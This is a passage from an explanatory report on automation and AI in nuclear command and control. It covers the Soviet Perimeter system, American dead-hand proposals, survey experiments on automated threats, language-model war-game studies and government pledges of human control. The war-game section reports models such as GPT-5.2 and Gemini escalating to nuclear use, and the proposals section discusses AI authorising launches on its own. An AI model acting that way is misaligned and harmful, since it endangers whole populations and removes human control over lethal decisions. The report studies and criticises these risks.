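The Soviet Union automated part of that judgement with a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. Most of what the public knows about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, several of whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for his book *The Dead Hand*. By most accounts it went on duty in 1985, after a test in which a rocket carrying a radio transmitter successfully ordered another missile to launch. Those accounts, and the shorter one by Schwartz and Horowitz, describe roughly this sequence:

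1. In a crisis, the leadership activated the system. Until then it could not start a launch.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure that nuclear explosions on Soviet territory would produce.
3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leaders. If it did, the decision stayed with them.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker.
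5. The officers could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People therefore had to act twice, once to activate the system and once in the bunker. Some descriptions leave out the officers. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin's War on the Rocks follow-up to their proposal five years earlier, goes straight from the loss of contact to the launch of the command rockets. Their first article quotes Hoffman's phrase "ultrafast and automated" to describe what happened after the leadership gave the order, but the phrase may describe only the last step, in which machines passed the order to the missiles.

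The account with officers is more convincing because it comes from people who worked on the system. They also said the Soviet leadership considered and rejected a fully automatic version. It is much less clear how free the officers were to refuse. A crew trained to launch whenever its checklist conditions were met might have behaved very much like a machine.

Most of the false warnings on record would not have triggered Perimeter. The moon over Norway, the faulty chip and the sunlit clouds did not shake the ground or release radiation. More plausibly, the system could have gone wrong if an accidental nuclear explosion had also cut communications after the leaders had turned it on.

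The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. A system cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, so Perimeter's main purpose may have been to reassure Soviet leaders that they did not have to launch on warning. Nobody knows whether it would have reassured them in a real crisis.

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Lowther and McGiffin report that Viktor Yesin, who led the same forces in the 1990s, later described it as improved and functioning. Neither man gave details that outsiders could check. There is no public evidence that Russia has removed the officers from the process or added modern AI to it.

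The United States never built an equivalent, although it had some of the parts. From 1967 to 1991 a few Minuteman missiles carried transmitters for broadcasting launch orders, but crews had to launch the missiles. War on the Rocks also describes a device in early B-52s that would detonate the bombs if enemy defences had incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. It was meant only to complete an attack already under way.

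### An American dead hand?

In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin proposed a system more automated than Perimeter. The president would approve responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces. It would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, without waiting for explosions.

They also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had little warning and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin were fairly open about the drawbacks of their own idea, writing that AI's failures are numerous and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as it can learn the board game Go.

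Their later article adds two modes. In manual mode, the system processes warning data and shows the president the option closest to the one he chose in peacetime. In automatic mode, it matches the detected attack to the nearest scenario and authorises the response itself. The president would switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

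Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving decision-making authority to AI, because the president has already chosen the responses. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, had described their original plan as giving AI control over the launch button. Field's description is more accurate for automatic mode. The president would have decided how to respond to an attack, but the machine would decide whether there was one, which is what officers had to judge in every past false warning.

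O'Brien replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Later in September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted the Pentagon to use AI in most of its work, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

The proposal's logic also has a gap, because much of the danger that Lowther and McGiffin describe comes from missiles that are hard to detect, and faster software cannot respond to an attack that its sensors have missed. Forces that can survive an attack, and several people authorised to order a launch, would address the fear that leaders will be killed without letting a machine judge warnings. That option has its own risks, as Eisenhower's instructions showed, but a commander can at least ask whether a report makes sense.

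Requiring the algorithms to agree is less of a safeguard than Lowther and McGiffin suggest when they compare them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The algorithms can fail together, as the programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, especially if they all read the same faulty data. Automatic mode would also be switched on in a crisis, when false alarms may well be more frequent.

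Schwartz and Horowitz collect further objections. Enemies might hack the system, or attack because they thought they could hack it. In war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, some groups had a way to exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this contributed to the 1983 war scare. VRYAN was only advisory, but because its output seemed objective, it could still make a mistaken belief look better supported.

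### Automation as a threat

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to deter a nuclear attack. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state might instead automate its weapons to frighten others into giving way.

A state that threatens another nuclear power with a nuclear attack may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such a contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect, because the computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless somebody had programmed it to take them into account.

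They tested this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Every participant first read a version in which President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read one or both of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used them. Putin kept control of the decision in one threat, while in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that the threat was in place.

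The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the British public. On average, they thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if the threat was automated. 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line with automation, compared with 11 per cent without. People also thought the risk of Russia using a nuclear weapon by mistake was 13 points higher with automation.

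A second survey of about 1,060 people, in February 2024, dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the second version to 117 Members of Parliament, who read all three threats.

| MPs' average answer | No explicit nuclear threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
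|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to whether MPs believed the threat, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line, a difference of roughly ten of the 117. This doesn't fit the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

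In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the study as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. They don't separate the MPs from the public, and for MPs the 2025 preprint supports only the claim about willingness to back down.

The study has other limits. It covers one country and one scenario, and it measures what individuals say they would support, not what a cabinet would do. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on. A real government would suspect that Putin had kept a secret override, and he would have good reason to keep one. To be fully convincing, he would have to give up control in a way that others could verify, which would also make the system most dangerous.

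The trigger in the scenario would add to that danger. The machine would have to recognise conventional missiles and strike aircraft near a war zone, where similar objects would fly every day. It would therefore have many more chances to make a mistake than a system watching for a nuclear attack, and testing could not show that even that system was reliable enough.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. Explicit threats of either kind made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending, so a state that used them might face better-armed opponents. But the spending would take years to matter, while the threat could work immediately. Russian politicians have already used Perimeter's reputation to make threats. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an argument online, and Trump announced the next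 day that he was moving two submarines.

### Language models in simulated crises

A state could also give up part of the decision more gradually, by letting AI systems advise on how to respond in a crisis. Several researchers have tested how language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave when playing national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, run imaginary countries in simplified conflicts. The models tended to escalate, and in rare cases chose nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

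The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

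News reports often said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's paper gives that figure for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another, it is the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with battlefield weapons.

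King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the 95 per cent figure for nuclear signalling and threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports a tactical detonation in 20 of the 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75 per cent for tactical use.

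The figure for tactical use probably overstates how often a side used a nuclear weapon. It counts every move at or above "limited nuclear use" on the scale, but two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities or launch a strategic strike. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat when nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in separate games and nobody fired later, the share of games with actual use would fall to 17 of 21, which is still 81 per cent.

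Some of the escalation was accidental. To imitate the confusion of war, the game gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Such accidents happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of them and objects that Payne's totals mix accidents with moves the models chose.

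The objection is fair. Of the three full-scale nuclear attacks in the games, Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Payne explains this in the text, but his table still lists GPT-5.2 as reaching strategic war in 14 per cent of its games.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and territory decided who won, so a concession was usually a losing move. Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced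 annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

Payne's games had no human players for comparison. He cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues as finding that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. Researchers are still building tests of this kind, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which also covers proliferation and arms control.

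Playing a war game is a different task from judging a warning. Payne's models learned after each turn exactly what the other side had done, and never had to work out from radar or satellite data whether an attack was happening. How cautiously or aggressively they played is therefore almost no evidence of how often a machine would accept a false warning and, for example, mistake the moon for missiles.

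In one scenario that came closer, both sides received high-confidence intelligence reports that the other was about to launch a massive nuclear strike. In one game, Claude rated its confidence in its intelligence about the opponent as only "moderate with significant gaps" and began by pulling its forces back. In another, Gemini launched a full-scale nuclear attack on the fourth turn. These are single games, but they show that two models can respond very differently to the same alarming report.

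The study is more relevant to machines that recommend a response than to machines that decide on one. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists. His most worrying result for that role is that GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

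The games with deadlines also used different and often more threatening scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The deadline was a final turn, known in advance, and whichever model was behind on that turn would lose. It didn't limit how long the models could reason, so the pressure was unlike that on a president with ten minutes to decide. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have made it seem much more cautious than it turned out to be.

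## Where is AI entering nuclear command, and what limits have governments accepted?

No government has said that it gives a language model anything like the role Payne's models played. Public evidence about AI in nuclear command mostly concerns more limited tasks, such as sorting sensor data and defending networks, and most of it comes from the United States.

### In use and in planning

Nuclear-weapon states already use older techniques that count as AI in their nuclear command systems, according to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024). The partly automated American warning systems are one example. Machine-learning systems could now be added.

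AI is also entering the cyber defence of the American nuclear command network, the only nuclear project that the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) name in their review of progress since 2024. They judge that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and has used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran.

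Other projects are still plans, or were in development when last reported. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

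General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes him as also saying that the command needed more data scientists and still had a gap to bridge before it could adopt AI in its nuclear systems, so it probably had little AI of this kind in service at the time.

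Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement, which Shanahan also quotes, unless "directly" excludes tools that only advise. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp's view fits the American evidence better, since few projects are known. There is much less evidence about Russia and China. Countries also define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, write that China uses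 the term mainly for software and technical systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for planning and decision-making.

Shanahan is more worried about AI outside the formal nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could. AI in one of those networks could shape what a president believed without anyone in the nuclear chain of command knowing. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. War on the Rocks (2026) refers to a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. If that account is right, the danger came from ordinary intelligence work, which a rule about launch authority would not cover.

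### What governments have promised

The pledges are worded similarly but cover different parts of the process. The broadest national pledge is in a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022 to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the evidence a leader receives. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, and that the US State Department had similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version.

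The US Congress used narrower language in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which says that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three concerns: how weapons systems function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. All three concern the weapons or what happens after the president has decided. The section's heading, reproduced in the policy database ETO AGORA, calls it a "Sense of Congress", which is normally a statement of opinion. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

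In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Their statement covers only the decision, not the warning that leads to it or the launch that follows.

In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The report omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which the Biden administration had used. Read literally, the new wording might require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president, though the phrase may have been cut just for length.

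Russia's report to the same conference states that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in an unofficial translation by the Arms Control Association. It doesn't specify which steps need a person, so Perimeter, in the version with duty officers in a bunker, would probably comply. Russia had earlier opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That objection is fair, but "a decisive role" is no clearer.

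India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), an Indian member of parliament told a UN committee in October that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". The later statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it replaces "will" with "should". Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear states to do the same. It also endorsed a 2024 summit document that repeats most of the 2022 wording.

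The Association lists no comparable statement from Israel or North Korea. The 2026 NPT conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it did not turn the national promises into a common one.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asks them to explain how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. In the preamble, it also cites automation bias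 and "shortened action and response windows", two concerns that the national pledges largely leave out.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Some accounts give the result as 115 to 8, which was the committee vote on 6 November, as recorded in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

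The preamble notes American, British, French and Chinese commitments to human control, so these votes do not show that the nuclear states reject it. They may have objected to the demand for human control over whole command systems, to publishing their doctrine, or to the references to eliminating nuclear weapons. A General Assembly resolution of this kind does not bind them.

The table shows which parts of the process each text requires people to control. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and no government has confirmed them.

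| Text | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Assumed | Yes, where "critical" |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | No | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US report, 2026 | Yes | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |
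| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| India, October 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, including the 2024 summit text | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese account of the meeting, which War on the Rocks quotes, included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control".

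They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His version covers more than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional forces. But it is also looser, since people can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and nobody has defined a "major" action.

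VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not present this general appeal as a joint military rule. The two presidents also issued a declaration with President Putin that day. Its full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

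Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent was probably describing a real conversation, but the 2024 statement is much better evidence of what China has accepted on nuclear weapons.

### The pledges against the record

People were already in the loop during every false warning on record. A rule that a person must authorise a launch would not have kept test data off NORAD's screens in November 1979 or stopped a chip from failing the following June. On B-59, the danger came from the person in the loop, Savitsky, when he called for the nuclear torpedo.

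A state that kept its pledge could not adopt the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, or a fully automatic Perimeter. This limit is useful because a machine that accepted any warning above its threshold would have accepted most of the false alarms.

But a state could keep its promise of human control and still leave its leader unable to judge a warning, because a president who simply follows a machine's assessment is still in the loop. In June 1980 officers could reject a false warning because they had separate displays of the sensor data. No pledge guarantees such displays, or the time to look at them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly argues that it is unclear what human control means once leaders depend on AI to keep up with events.

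The 2022 promise about "informing" decisions would be almost impossible to keep if taken literally, because computers already turn radar echoes into missile tracks before anybody sees them. The three governments presumably mean that a person reviews the result at some stage, but they have not said which. Su and colleagues find that nuclear states generally have also yet to define the specific actions that must stay under human oversight. A more useful rule might require duty officers to see data from at least two kinds of sensor that has not passed through the same software.

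Other states also can't easily check whether a government is keeping its promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but a launch system that needs a person could look identical from outside to one that doesn't. War on the Rocks lists the difficulty of detecting cheating as one reason AI arms control is unlikely soon.

### Safeguards against particular failures

More specific measures can be compared with the failures they might have prevented.

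| Measure | Past failure it addresses | What it would not have helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Safety kits left uninstalled before Goldsboro | Faults that reviewers did not think to look for |
| Separating test from live data | NORAD, November 1979 | The faulty chip of June 1980 |
| Independent sensors that officers can read directly | NORAD, June 1980, and the Soviet satellites in 1983 | Real rockets, as in March 1980 and January 1995 |
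| Longer decision time | Mount Hebo, October 1979, when a decision would have had to come within minutes | Weapon accidents, or a crew out of contact, as on B-59 |
| Incident reporting between states | India's missile, March 2022 | The first minutes, before a call gets through |
| Launch notification | The Norwegian rocket, if the notice had reached the radar operators | Warnings with no real launch behind them |

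**Fail-safe reviews** are regular, independent checks on whether anyone could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. An outside panel can find many problems, as Drell's did when it examined American warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave as designed or that testing can validate them. Reviewers would also need to reassess an AI model whenever its developers changed it.

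Secrecy is a serious objection to a review, because the reviewers would learn a country's worst weaknesses, and a leaked report would help an attacker. A government can give a small panel security clearance, but other countries then have to trust the panel's conclusions. A review would also be large and expensive. Hays complains that too many organisations share responsibility for modernising the American command system, so reviewers might struggle to find anyone able to fix the problems they found.

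NORAD built a separate facility to keep test data apart from live data only after simulated attack data misled officers in 1979, though the facility cost little compared with nuclear forces. AI makes this separation more important, because developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, which would create more of the same kind of data. But a test system never quite matches the live one, and NORAD had to use the live system to find the June 1980 fault.

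Northrop's software might have recognised the object over Oregon in October 1979 as a falling rocket body, but it would not have helped with the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when the sensors were working correctly. Agahi suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors, but this would have missed the June 1980 fault, which was not in the sensors. Combining data from independent sensors, as the Defense Innovation Unit plans to do, could make them quicker to compare, but it would be a step backwards if the combined picture replaced the separate displays.

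Some proposals would give leaders more time to decide whether to launch. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and India has promoted a UN resolution since 1998 that supports taking weapons off high alert. The model by Barrett and colleagues suggests that keeping missile submarines away from the other side's coast would also lengthen decision time.

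The main objection to slowing launches is that it could weaken deterrence. Forces that take longer to launch are easier to destroy, and rushing to restore readiness in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. This objection is much weaker for submarines at sea. Inspectors could confirm that a state had removed warheads from its missiles, but not that its president would wait for an explosion before firing. Still, a state can decide on its own to wait, which would reduce its risk of a mistaken launch even if its rivals did nothing.

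The Association also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks could prevent a launch but not start one, though a military command would still worry that they might block a valid order.

**Reporting incidents and launches.** War on the Rocks compares the new US–Chinese channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up risk reduction centres, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Such arrangements are voluntary and easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

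Governments may also hide an AI failure because reporting it would reveal what their systems can do. After the September summit, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up", referring to sharing AI with China. But an urgent warning need not reveal much. India could have told Pakistan that its missile was unarmed and that no others were coming, without disclosing anything about how the missile worked.
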